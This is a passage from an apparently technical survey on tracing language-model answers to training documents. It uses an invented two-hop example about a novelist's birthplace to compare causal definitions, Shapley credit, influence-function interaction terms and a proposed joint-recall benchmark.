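The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 64.3% to 72.3% with two articles per sequence. The advantage depended on letting the model attend from one article to another. Without attention between articles, and with a batch size of 64 sequences, Gemma scored 60.3% with pairs and 60.1% with single articles. The advantage also depended on changing the groups on each pass through the articles. With the same pairs in the same order throughout, accuracy was 57.0%, slightly lower than with no packing.

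The models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so these scores don't measure latent recall. Part of the gain came from better recall of the articles. With pairs, Gemma chose the right titles more often, and it got the text wrong for 11.1% of the correctly chosen articles, down from 15.5%. The experiment therefore does not show that packing helps models combine facts without writing them down.

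Packing still complicates tracing. If A and B were packed into the same training sequence, the gradient from B depended partly on A, and computing each document's gradient separately would not capture that dependence. The model could also have learned a direct link between The Glass Harbour and Tarvik, even if no document mentions both. A researcher would need the training sequences as well as the documents to check for this.

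### Testing a single answer for composition

A researcher could adapt the mixed design of Balesni and colleagues to test whether a model can use one particular fact, Solen's birthplace, as a second step. The researcher would teach the model that Solen wrote an invented novel, "Grey Lantern", and then ask where the person who wrote "Grey Lantern" was born. No document connects that title with Tarvik, her birthplace. If the model answers "Tarvik", but not when it is taught that someone else wrote the book, it has probably combined the new fact with what it knew about Solen.

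This would show that the model can combine the facts, but not that it did so for The Glass Harbour. To test that, the researcher would have to retrain the model without any document or packed sequence that mentions both the novel and the town. If it still answers "Tarvik", the next step is to train it twice more, once without any statement of who wrote the novel and once without any statement of where Solen was born. If the model learned a shortcut from the title to the town, it should still answer "Tarvik" in both runs. If it combines the two facts, it should fail in both.

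## Why a composed fact has no single training source

Suppose a model gives Tarvik as the birthplace of the author of The Glass Harbour. It fails to answer if it is retrained without document A, which names Mira Solen as the author, or if it is retrained without document B, which gives her birthplace. The model evidently combines the two facts, as some models can, so neither document alone is the source of the answer.

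Philosophers and legal scholars studied effects with several causes long before anyone traced language models' answers to training documents. Their definitions help to separate three questions that the word "source" can refer to: whether the model needed a document to give the answer, whether that document was enough on its own, and how much of the answer should be attributed to it.

### Documents as joint causes

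Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened but for someone's action. The leave-one-out effect applies this test to a document, and A and B are both but-for causes of the answer. This is joint necessity, in which a model needs each of several documents and none is enough alone. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proves that a but-for cause also counts as a cause under every version of the formal definition he first proposed with Judea Pearl. It is therefore hard to dispute that A and B both cause the answer.

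The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, explained how something can be a cause without being enough by itself. Investigators may conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire, although the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. A fire could also have started without the short circuit, for instance from an overturned oil stove. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, *A* is an INUS condition of a result *P* if, for some *X* and *Y*,

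$$P \iff (A \text{ and } X) \text{ or } Y$$

and neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient for *P* by itself.

For document A, *P* is the answer "Tarvik", and *X* is document B plus any other training the model needs to combine facts. *Y* is every other way the model could reach the answer, such as training on a page that states where the novel's author was born. The definition applies equally well if we swap A and B, so it gives no reason to single out either document as the real source.

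Mackie added that people who call something "the cause" usually imply that no other sufficient condition was present. Training corpora often contain several sufficient conditions for the same answer. If two pages state Solen's birthplace in different words, and either would have taught it to the model, removing only one doesn't change the model's answer. In this case of overdetermination, the but-for test counts neither page as a cause, even though the model could not have given the answer without at least one of them.

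Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, discuss the same problem in law. Two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the but-for test, neither fire was a cause. They prefer a test that Wright named NESS in 1985, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", developing an idea of the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. Each fire forms such a set with the house, the oxygen and the wind, so both fires are causes. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars regarded Wright's analysis as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

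The NESS test also covers conditions that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If three people vote for a proposal that needs two votes, each vote is a cause, because each completes a sufficient pair with one of the others. Suppose a model must train on two mentions of a birthplace to remember it, and the corpus has three. Removing any one mention would not change the model's answer, and no mention is enough alone, but by the same test all three are causes of the answer.

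Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare two forest fires, each started by two arsonists who each drop a lit match. In the first forest, either match would have been enough, while the second needed both. Under their definition, each match is a cause in both forests. For the first forest, they show the effect of one match by supposing that the other was not lit. Halpern later revised the definition so that other facts could only be held at their actual values. With the second match still lit, that forest burns whether or not the first arsonist acts, so the cause is now the pair of matches and each match is only "part of a cause". Two paraphrases of Solen's birthplace would be two causes under the earlier definition and two parts of one cause under the later one.

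Halpern and Pearl do distinguish the two forests when it comes to explanation. One match explains the fire if it would have been enough on its own, but if the fire needed both matches, naming only one leaves people wondering how the fire spread. Similarly, either paraphrase explains how a model knows Solen's birthplace, but Document B alone does not explain how the model got from The Glass Harbour to Tarvik.

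### Three cases with numbers

Let *N* be the set of documents under consideration. For any subset *S* of *N*, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if a model trained on *S* and the corpus outside *N* answers correctly, and 0 otherwise. The leave-one-out effect of document *i* is *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*). The effect is now a change in correctness rather than in loss, but a positive value still means that the document supported the answer.

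The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit. Add the documents one at a time, record how much *v* rises when each arrives, and average over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(S_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, π is one of the *n*! orders, and *S*_π(*i*) is the set of documents that come before *i* in that order. The orders are used only for averaging and are unrelated to the order of training.

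When the answer needs both documents, A and B, *v* is 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise. Removing either document lowers *v* from 1 to 0, so each leave-one-out effect is 1. These effects add up to 2, although there is only one correct answer to account for. The Shapley value averages what each document adds over the two possible orders. In each order, the first document adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each document's Shapley value is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.

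**Two paraphrases of one fact.** Now the question is where Solen was born, and documents B₁ and B₂ both state the answer. The model answers correctly if it was trained on either one. Removing either document leaves *v* at 1 because the other remains, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. In any order, the first of the two documents adds 1 and the second adds 0, so averaging over the orders again gives each a Shapley value of 1/2.

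**Two copies of A and one of B.** The question is about the novel's author again, but two websites carry document A. The model needs B and at least one copy of A. Removing either copy changes nothing, while removing B makes the model fail, so the leave-one-out effects are 0, 0 and 1. There are six orders:

| Order | Document that raises *v* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, B | B |
| A₂, A₁, B | B |
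| A₁, B, A₂ | B |
| A₂, B, A₁ | B |
| B, A₁, A₂ | A₁ |
| B, A₂, A₁ | A₂ |

B completes the answer in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each copy of A completes it in one order, so its value is 1/6.

The next table adds the effect of each document on its own, *v*({*i*}) − *v*(∅), which measures whether it is sufficient without the others.

| Case | Document | Removed from the full set | Added alone | Shapley value |
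|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both needed | B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two paraphrases | B₁ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two paraphrases | B₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two copies of A | A₁ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two copies of A | A₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Two copies of A | B | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

Necessity, sufficiency and share of credit are therefore different properties of a document. Every document in the first two cases has a Shapley value of 1/2, although each is necessary in one case and sufficient in the other. A leave-one-out effect of 0 also doesn't prove that a document is useless, because deleting both paraphrases would leave the model unable to answer.

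In the last case, the model needs document B because B is part of both sufficient pairs, A₁ with B and A₂ with B, but it does not need either particular pair. Mackie gives a similar example from cricket. A team's wicket-keeper is injured, so he cannot bat, and his substitute drops an important catch. The loss of his batting or the dropped catch would have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat, but the injury was necessary because it led to both.

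Adding up individual effects hides these interactions. The leave-one-out effects total 2, 0 and 1 in the three cases, but removing all the documents at once lowers *v* by 1 each time. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the usual influence score for a group is such a sum, because it relies on a first-order approximation. The actual effect of retraining without the group need not equal that sum. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found signs of both kinds of interaction among the training images of a small image classifier. Very similar images were often redundant, while some images from different classes had a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

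### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

A real model gives "Tarvik" a probability, and the scale used to measure it can change whether two documents seem to help each other. Suppose the probability is 1% without A or B, 5% with either one, and 15% with both, while the most likely wrong answer always has 10%. The table shows what either document adds when it comes first or second.

| Measure of the answer | Added first | Added second | Total for both |
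|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first (1) or not (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Log-probability | 1.61 | 1.10 | 2.71 |

The documents are complementary when measured by rank or probability, because each adds more when the other is already present. On the log-probability scale, which the loss uses, they are partly redundant, because adding one document multiplies the probability by five and adding the other then multiplies it by only three. The model and the documents are the same in every row, so a claim that two documents are redundant needs to specify the scale.

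Probabilities also make it harder to tell a cause from an irrelevant condition. Removing either of two paraphrases might lower the answer's probability from 0.97 to 0.96, so each would be a but-for cause of the exact value of 0.97. Wright and Puppe reject a similar move in law. Some writers defend the but-for test in the case of the merging fires by describing the injury in more detail, for example as the destruction of the house with a particular pattern of debris. Each fire was necessary for that exact pattern. But enough detail can make anything a cause, even the hat an injured person wore, if the description of the injury includes it.

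Removing almost any document from a corpus may change the sixth decimal place of the probability a model gives to the correct answer. A researcher who counts every such change as an effect will therefore find millions of causes, most of them uninteresting. Counting only changes in whether the model answers correctly avoids this, but it misses documents that support the answer when the others would be enough without them. A compromise is to count a document only if removing it lowers the probability by some minimum, such as one percentage point, but the list of causes then depends on the minimum the researcher chooses.

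### The order of training

The function *v* depends on which documents are in the training data but not on when the model trains on them. Halpern shows why timing matters with a well-known example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

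Something similar can happen with two paraphrases. Suppose the model trains on B₁ many times, until it gives "Tarvik" a probability of 0.95, and trains on B₂ only later. By then, the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient for "Tarvik" is only 0.05, so the model learns little from B₂. Without B₁, the factor would have been close to 1, and the model could have learned the birthplace from B₂. Both documents have a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2, although the model learned the birthplace mostly from B₁ in this run.

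The comparison with the bottle has limits because a model can forget a fact, while a broken bottle stays broken. If "Tarvik" had fallen back to 0.40 by the time the model reached B₂, the later document would have restored a fading fact, and both documents would have contributed to the final answer.

Halpern separates the two throws by adding variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be a record of how each training step changed the probability of "Tarvik". It would show that B₁ raised the probability first. It could still miss a document that barely changed the probability at the time but made a later document easier to learn from. Document A might have this effect if the model learned Solen's birthplace afterwards.

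### Randomness between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the documents in random order, so a model might learn to combine A and B in one run but not in another. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore ask how removing a document changes the distribution of outputs over many runs, rather than the output of a single run.

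There are several ways to measure such a change. Suppose that with the full corpus, every run gives "Tarvik" a probability of 0.6. Without a certain document, half of the runs give it 0.3 and the other half 0.9. The mean is still 0.6, so the document has no influence on the average. But removing it raises the variance from 0 to 0.09, so the document makes the result more dependable across runs. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far the outputs must move on average to turn one into the other, is 0.3.

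Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this kind of difference in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the distribution of predictions the most. Removing the second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. In an image generator, the training images ranked as most influential also differed between the two measures and a ranking based on a single run.

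Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that comparing one training run with the document to one without it does not isolate the document's effect, even when both runs use the same random choices. Because training processes documents in fixed-size batches, removing one can change when the model reaches each of the others, and small differences early in training can grow until the two runs end with very different weights. They also tested an image classifier by removing 5,000 training images that influence functions had identified as harmful. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by their average estimated effect over ten models than when they chose them separately for each model.

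Averaging may also explain why influence methods have predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining poorly. In another experiment, predicted and actual effects were almost uncorrelated in individual runs but clearly correlated after averaging over many runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They also prove that influence functions approximate how outputs shift over many runs if training lasts long enough and meets some other conditions. The proof does not assume that the loss has a unique minimum. Their experiments did not include language models, and pretraining a large model even twice is expensive.

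Noise matters most for overdetermined facts. Suppose 70% of runs with the full corpus produce a correct answer. If removing A lowers this to 5%, a handful of runs with A and a handful without it are enough to detect the difference. If removing one of many paraphrases lowers it to 69%, researchers would need about 17,000 runs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error.

An average over runs also may not explain why a particular model gave its answer. Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as what gave a particular smoker cancer. The distribution over runs shows what training on document A tends to do, but a user who asks why this model said "Tarvik" is asking about a single run, which may have been unusual.

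### Whether "source" is an ill-posed question

One response to all these cases is that the question "What is the source of this answer?" is merely underspecified. Mackie makes a similar point about "What causes influenza?", which could be about what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who do not, or, assuming the virus is present, about why only some of the people exposed to it fall ill. The answer depends on the assumed background, which Mackie calls the causal field. Likewise, the source is document A for a model that has already learned document B, B for a model that has already learned A, and the pair if neither is part of the background.

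Whether particular documents caused a model's answer has a definite result once a researcher specifies which documents to remove, what text to keep, how to train the model, how to measure the answer and how to average over runs. The result depends on these choices, and it may be impractical to compute. Halpern and Pearl defend the same kind of dependence in their definition of causation, where whether one event caused another depends on the model of the situation. They consider this useful because it focuses debate on which model represents the situation better.

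The opposing view is that the answer depends too heavily on these choices. There may be many minimal sufficient sets of documents. If a corpus has 20 copies of A and 100 statements of Solen's birthplace, any copy of A together with any of the statements is such a set, which makes 2,000 different "sources". The sets can also change when someone adds a single page. Suppose the corpus has one copy each of A and B, then gains the notice that Tarvik will host a reading of The Glass Harbour, and the model learns a shortcut from it. The leave-one-out effects of A and B fall from 1 to 0, although neither document has changed. Their Shapley values fall from 1/2 to 1/6 each, and the notice gets 2/3.

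The large number of sufficient sets is manageable because, in the corpus without the notice, there are only two minimal sets whose removal would make the model fail: all 20 copies of A, or all 100 statements of the birthplace. Someone who wants the model to stop giving the answer needs only one of these sets and can ignore the 2,000 pairs. The results should also change with the corpus, since a new route to the answer makes A and B less necessary. Differences between runs are harder to deal with. If the model from one run combines A and B while the model from another learns the shortcut, no single minimal set describes what both models use, and researchers can report only how often each set is enough.

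Shares of credit are easier to criticize as arbitrary. Butler and colleagues list formulas for the Shapley value and several alternatives, all calculated from the same function *v*. One alternative, the Banzhaf value, averages what a document adds over all subsets of the other documents instead of over all orders. With two copies of A and one of B, B can join four subsets: the empty set, A₁ alone, A₂ alone, and both copies. B adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to each of the others, so its value is 3/4. Each copy of A adds 1 only when B is present and the other copy is not, so its value is 1/4. The total is 5/4, and scaling it to 1 gives each copy of A a share of 1/5 and B a share of 3/5, compared with 1/6 and 2/3 under the Shapley value.

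The Shapley value is the only rule that always makes the shares add up to the total, gives equal shares to interchangeable documents, gives nothing to documents that never make a difference, and gives each document a share of a combined task equal to the sum of its shares in the separate tasks. But these conditions do not determine what counts as one document. A gets 1/2 if we treat its two copies as a single document, but the copies get only 1/3 between them if we count them separately. A publisher paid by Shapley value would therefore lose money by posting a second copy of A. Yet the publisher of one of two paraphrases would gain by copying it, because three interchangeable pages would get 1/3 each, raising the publisher's share from 1/2 to 2/3.

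The choice of unit also affects which sources count as contributors. Wright and Puppe disagree about a case in which an injury requires a certain amount of a toxin, one source releases exactly that amount, and another releases half as much. Wright counts the smaller source as a cause because its toxin, combined with part of the larger release, could be enough to cause the injury. Puppe doesn't, because the larger source was enough by itself and the smaller one was not.

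The same disagreement arises over documents. Suppose a model needs 20 mentions of Tarvik to learn Solen's birthplace, and one page has 20 mentions while another has 10. If the unit is a page, the smaller page never makes a difference, so its Shapley value is 0. If the unit is a mention, all 30 are interchangeable, so the smaller page gets 1/3 of the credit. Retraining could confirm how many mentions the model needs, but not which unit is correct.

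The case for calling the question underspecified is therefore strongest for necessity and sufficiency, because precise questions about them have definite answers, at least as an average over runs. Critics are right that no such experiment determines a unique way to divide credit, and that it is a mistake to ask for one document when the answer needed two. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

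The purpose of a trace can settle some of the choices. A reader checking the claim that the author of The Glass Harbour was born in Tarvik needs one sufficient set, such as A and B. Developers who want to remove the answer from a future model need a set whose deletion leaves no way to derive it. Purpose alone doesn't settle how to pay publishers, because that also requires a view about what they deserve. Wright and Puppe similarly urge lawyers to separate causation from responsibility, establishing what contributed to an injury before deciding who should pay.

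## Whether attribution methods find both documents behind a two-hop answer

Suppose a model answers "Where was the author of The Glass Harbour born?" with "Tarvik" by combining documents A and B. A complete trace would return both documents. Whether an attribution method can do this depends on whether it compares words, overall meaning or gradients.

### What each kind of method should return

Word matching can connect the question to A through the novel's title. It can connect the question to B through "born", and also through "Tarvik" if the search includes the model's answer. But neither the question nor the answer contains "Mira Solen", the name that distinguishes B from pages about other people born in the town.

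This matters more as the corpus grows. Suppose it has a million documents, with the novel's title in 20 of them, "Tarvik" in 300 and "born" in 50,000. The weight BM25 gives a word is roughly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain it. If we treat the title as one word and ignore document length, a search for the question and answer together gives these scores:

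| Document | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a public reading in Tarvik | Title, "Tarvik" | 18.9 |
| B | "Tarvik", "born" | 11.1 |
| Page about anyone else born in Tarvik | "Tarvik", "born" | 11.1 |
| A | Title | 10.8 |

If 100 pages report a birth in Tarvik, B ties with the other 99, and A ranks below all 100. The notice ranks first even if the model learned nothing from it.

A researcher can improve the search by doing it in two steps, adding Solen's name from A to the second search. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) separates questions that need this from comparison questions, which contain enough information to find both documents. *Reasoning over Public and Private Data in Retrieval-Based Systems* (2022) measured the benefit for embedding-based search. A model that answered from pairs of passages found in two steps scored 26.4 F1 points higher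 than one that used passages found in a single step. The two-step model could also read about twice as much text at a time, so better searching may not account for the whole gain.

A single embedding search favours text that resembles the whole question, so it would probably return pages about The Glass Harbour, possibly including A, and pages about where other novelists were born. B is less likely to appear because it is a short statement about someone the question does not name. Two-step searching also helps find B here, but it would return A and B even if the model had guessed the answer.

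A gradient method could find both documents without knowing the bridge name, because the model itself makes the connection. Let *x* be the strength of the model's lookup from the title to Solen, and *y* the strength of its lookup from Solen to Tarvik. Each is 1 if the model has fully learned the fact and 0 if it has not. If the support for the right answer is *s* = *xy*, then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}=y,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial y}=x$$

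Training on A raises *x*, so A's score is proportional to *y*. Likewise, B's score is proportional to *x*. If the model has learned both facts, both documents get credit. If it never learned where Solen was born, A gets no credit, which is correct because A then has no effect on the answer.

This assumes that B strengthens the same lookup that the two-hop question uses. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) describes three ways a model could answer such questions and what each would require from the training data. The last column of the table adds what a gradient method should find in each case.

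| How the model answers | What the training data must contain | What a gradient method should find |
|---|---|---|
| From a stored list of two-hop answers | The combined fact | Text with the combined fact, but not A or B |
| With a separate function for each lookup | A's fact as a first step and B's as a second step | A, and text that taught Solen's birthplace as a second step |
| With one function used twice | Both facts, in any position | A and B |

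Ordinary language models may be closest to the middle row. In the small models of Zhang and colleagues, training on single facts mainly changed the lower layers, but the second lookup had to happen in the upper ones. B's gradient may therefore share little with the part of the query's gradient for the second lookup, so the method could rank A highly and miss B.

### Why the two effects do not add up

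Influence functions estimate the effect of removing several documents by adding their individual scores. In the example, *x* and *y* are both 1. Removing either A or B alone lowers *s* from 1 to 0, so the linear estimate of −1 is right for each document. The two estimates add up to −2, but removing both documents also lowers *s* only from 1 to 0.

Multiplying out the product shows what is missing:

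$$(1+\Delta x)(1+\Delta y)-1=\Delta x+\Delta y+\Delta x\,\Delta y$$

Removing both documents makes Δ*x* and Δ*y* each equal to −1, so the two linear terms add up to −2. The last term is the mixed second derivative, ∂²*s*/∂*x*∂*y* = 1, multiplied by both changes. It contributes +1, which brings the total to the true value of −1. The correction is exact because *xy* has no higher derivatives.

Two paraphrases of one fact produce a different error. If either paraphrase is enough, the support is *x* + *y* − *xy*.

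| | Both documents needed | Either document enough |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate for one document | −1 | 0 |
| Linear estimate for both | −2 | 0 |
| Mixed second derivative | 1 | −1 |
| Corrected estimate for both | −1 | −1 |
| True change for both | −1 | −1 |

A linear method can therefore still identify A and B as the documents behind a composed answer, and its only error is in predicting the effect of removing both. For paraphrases, it can miss the documents altogether.

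Retraining can show which case applies. With *v* again recording whether a model trained on the documents in brackets answers correctly, the interaction is

$$v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

This is 1 if the answer needs both documents and −1 if either is enough. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applied this kind of test to words in a model's input. The researchers planted rules that made a decision depend on two words. Once they had identified the words, the sign was right in 98% to 100% of cases. With training documents, measuring each of the four values requires training a model instead of running a single query.

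The scale also matters here. If the probability of "Tarvik" is *xy*, the loss is −log *x* − log *y*, whose mixed second derivative is zero. A method that looks for interactions in the loss could therefore find none between A and B, even though the answer needs both. In the experiments on input words, probabilities also worked best when a decision needed both words, while log-odds helped when either word was enough.

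### Methods for groups of examples

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding up the estimated effects of removing individual training examples predicts the effect of removing them together. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier, on five datasets that included spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they chose 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, mostly examples with something in common, and retrained without each group. The predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99), but the predictions were usually too small.

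Redundancy would produce this kind of error, because removing some of several similar examples makes the rest matter more. The error for A and B is in the opposite direction, because the prediction is twice the true effect. Koh and colleagues also show that the close correlation need not hold for all data.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved the estimate of how far a model's weights move when a group of training examples is missing. The second-order part of this movement is proportional to *m*²/*N*² when *m* of *N* examples are removed, so it is usually negligible for one example but can be large for a group. When they removed half of the training data from a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, including the second-order part improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining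 by over 55%. None of the methods they tried gave good estimates for deep networks.

Their correction would not fix the example with *xy*, where the estimated changes in *x* and *y* are already correct. The error comes from assuming that the output changes linearly with *x* and *y*.

Heo and colleagues correct this second error with interaction-aware influence functions, which they introduced in May 2026. They keep the first-order estimate of the change in weights, δ, but add a second-order term for the quantity they want to explain, *f*:

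$$f(\theta+\delta)-f(\theta)\approx \nabla f^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_f\,\delta$$

Here *H*_f contains the second derivatives of *f*, not those of the training loss. For *f* = *xy*, it has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. When both entries of δ are −1, the first term is −2 and the second is +1, so the formula gives the correct change of −1.

The researchers checked their estimates by retraining on six combinations of model and dataset. Four used image classifiers, and two used models that predicted numerical values from the Concrete and Parkinsons datasets. Each group consisted of one training example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs, usually 400 in total. The new term improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction either made little difference or substantially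 worsened the result.

Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting models averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 57.3 when the examples were chosen by simple influence scores and 63.0 when they were chosen at random. This suggests that the interaction term helps avoid redundant examples, but it does not show how accurately the method predicts the effect of removing a group from a language model's training data.

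The retraining tests also used groups of similar examples, which are more likely to be redundant than to depend on each other. The tests treated *H*_f as block-diagonal, which sets second derivatives between different blocks of weights to zero and may cause another problem for two-hop answers. If the blocks correspond to layers, and the two lookups take place in different layers, this removes the term that corrects the estimate, so the prediction for *xy* would go back to −2.

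Butler and colleagues look for interactions between training examples without using gradients. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs results from models trained on many random subsets of the data. For a given test image, it records how far each model's score for the right class exceeds its highest score for a wrong one. It then fits decision trees that predict this margin from which training examples were present, and extracts the interactions from the trees. These include redundancy and synergy, in which the model needs several examples together to classify the image correctly.

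ProxySPEX works best when important combinations contain smaller parts that also matter, as is the case for a composed answer. Suppose each training subset has a 50% chance of including document A and, independently, the same chance of including document B. Models trained with A then answer correctly half the time and models trained without it never do, so A has a visible effect even though it is not enough by itself.

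But Butler and colleagues applied the method to training data only for image classifiers. With language models, they used it to study parts of the input and attention heads, which move information between tokens. Those experiments only required running an existing model repeatedly, whereas tracing a language model's training documents would require a new training run for every subset of documents.

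Other work tests attribution on language models without measuring interactions between documents. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), whose tests include BERT, scores whole groups of training examples at once. This is up to 50 times faster, but for influence functions a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Pythia language models. It varies a model's weights at random and measures how the losses on a training example and a query change together. This captures interactions between weights, but it still scores each training example separately.

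Even for single examples, linear estimates can be inaccurate. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing an example from one training step changes all the later steps. The best method's estimates had a rank correlation with retraining results of 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the learning rate, and 0.28 to 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In experiments on small image classifiers, the error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps. If the same is true of language models, a method may estimate A's influence less accurately than B's just because A came earlier in training.

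*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) includes a term for interactions between pairs of examples, which requires one extra backward pass per training step. But the method calculates credit separately for each step, so it can detect an interaction between the two documents behind an answer only if they are in the same batch.

### The nearest evidence on recovering both documents

No published experiment appears to measure how often an attribution method finds both training documents behind a two-hop answer. The closest results concern either passages in a prompt or single training documents.

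*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) traced answers to text in the prompt using an attention head that tends to focus on the source of the answer. On HotpotQA's multi-passage questions, the F1 score for Llama 3 8B was 0.59 for one hop and 0.51 for two. For Vicuna, it fell from 0.57 to 0.47. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items selected. If the items are whole passages, a method that always finds one of the two correct passages and selects nothing else scores 0.67, so a score of 0.51 does not show that the method often found both. The researchers identified the attention head without using multi-hop questions, and they suggest that using them would improve the results.

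*DataDignity* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can trace a response to the training document that supports it. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, adds 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to a model's training data. It also includes reworded versions of the articles and misleading documents on the same topics, so methods cannot succeed by matching words alone. A two-hop benchmark could use the same safeguards, but FakeWiki requires methods to find only one supporting document. CATT's sorting task does not test two-hop attribution either, because it tests whether methods find documents about a single rule.

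Results for single facts can at least suggest what to expect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Let *r*_A and *r*_B be the shares of questions for which a method finds A and B. The share for which it finds both must satisfy

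$$\max(0,\;r_A+r_B-1)\;\le\; r_{AB}\;\le\;\min(r_A,r_B)$$

If the method finds each document 55% of the time, it finds both for 10% to 55% of questions, or about 30% if the two successes are independent. If it finds each 30% of the time, it finds both for 0% to 30% of questions, or 9% if the successes are independent. These figures may be too high for two-hop questions, since the question doesn't mention the person document B is about.

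### How to test recovery directly

A sound test would start with several hundred invented chains like the one about Solen and put the two facts of each chain in separate documents and training sequences. Each fact may need several paraphrases, which the test should treat as one unit.

The model must also be able to combine the facts, which is difficult. The language models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned performed no better than chance when both facts were invented and in separate documents. One option is to use a looped model like that of Zhang and colleagues. Another is to use the training data in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which contains the single facts, plus statements that link each bridge entity to itself, but no two-hop questions. These statements are meant to help the model start the second lookup from the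 result of the first. They may therefore influence the answer too, so the test should score them separately instead of counting them as errors.

To confirm that the model combines the facts, researchers would compare its answers after training on both documents, only A, only B, or neither. Four training runs could test every chain under all four conditions. Researchers would divide the chains into four sets, apply a different condition to each set within a run, and rotate the conditions between runs. Repeating this with five random seeds would take 20 runs. The design works only if removing documents from one chain has little effect on the others, which researchers could check by changing how they divide the chains.

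They would then run the attribution methods on the models trained with all the documents, using only chains that models answer reliably when trained on both documents and fail when either is missing. The corpus should also contain documents that look relevant but don't support the answer, such as pages about other people born in Tarvik and pages that mention the novel but not its author. These would reduce the advantage BM25 gets from shared words, which Jiao and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for allowing.

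The score should count a question as correct only if both documents rank in the top *k*:

$$\text{joint recall at }k=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathbf 1\big[\max(\text{rank}_A,\text{rank}_B)\le k\big]$$

where *Q* is the number of questions. A method that always ranked A first and never found B would score 0. Averaging the recall of the two documents would give it 50%. The mean reciprocal rank that Akyürek and colleagues used would give it full marks, because it considers only the highest-ranked correct document.

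The same training runs could test predictions of the effect of removing both documents. If the model needs both, adding their individual effects should predict about twice the actual drop in accuracy, and a good second-order method should come closer. Researchers should make this comparison on probabilities as well as on the loss, because the interaction may disappear in the loss.

A high joint score could still come from names and phrases that the documents share with the question and answer. Running the method on a second model that has learned both facts but cannot combine them would test for this. BM25 would rank the documents the same way for both models. A method that measures influence should give A and B much less credit in the second model, because removing them would hardly change its answer.

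## Documents that teach a model how to retrieve and use facts

A model may have learned both facts behind a two-hop answer but fail to combine them because it has had too little training in using one fact to look up another. It can also fail to recall a single fact if it has not learned to retrieve that fact in response to a particular kind of prompt. Documents that mention neither Mira Solen nor Tarvik can teach these skills, so they may contribute to an answer about her birthplace.

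### Learning to answer a form of question

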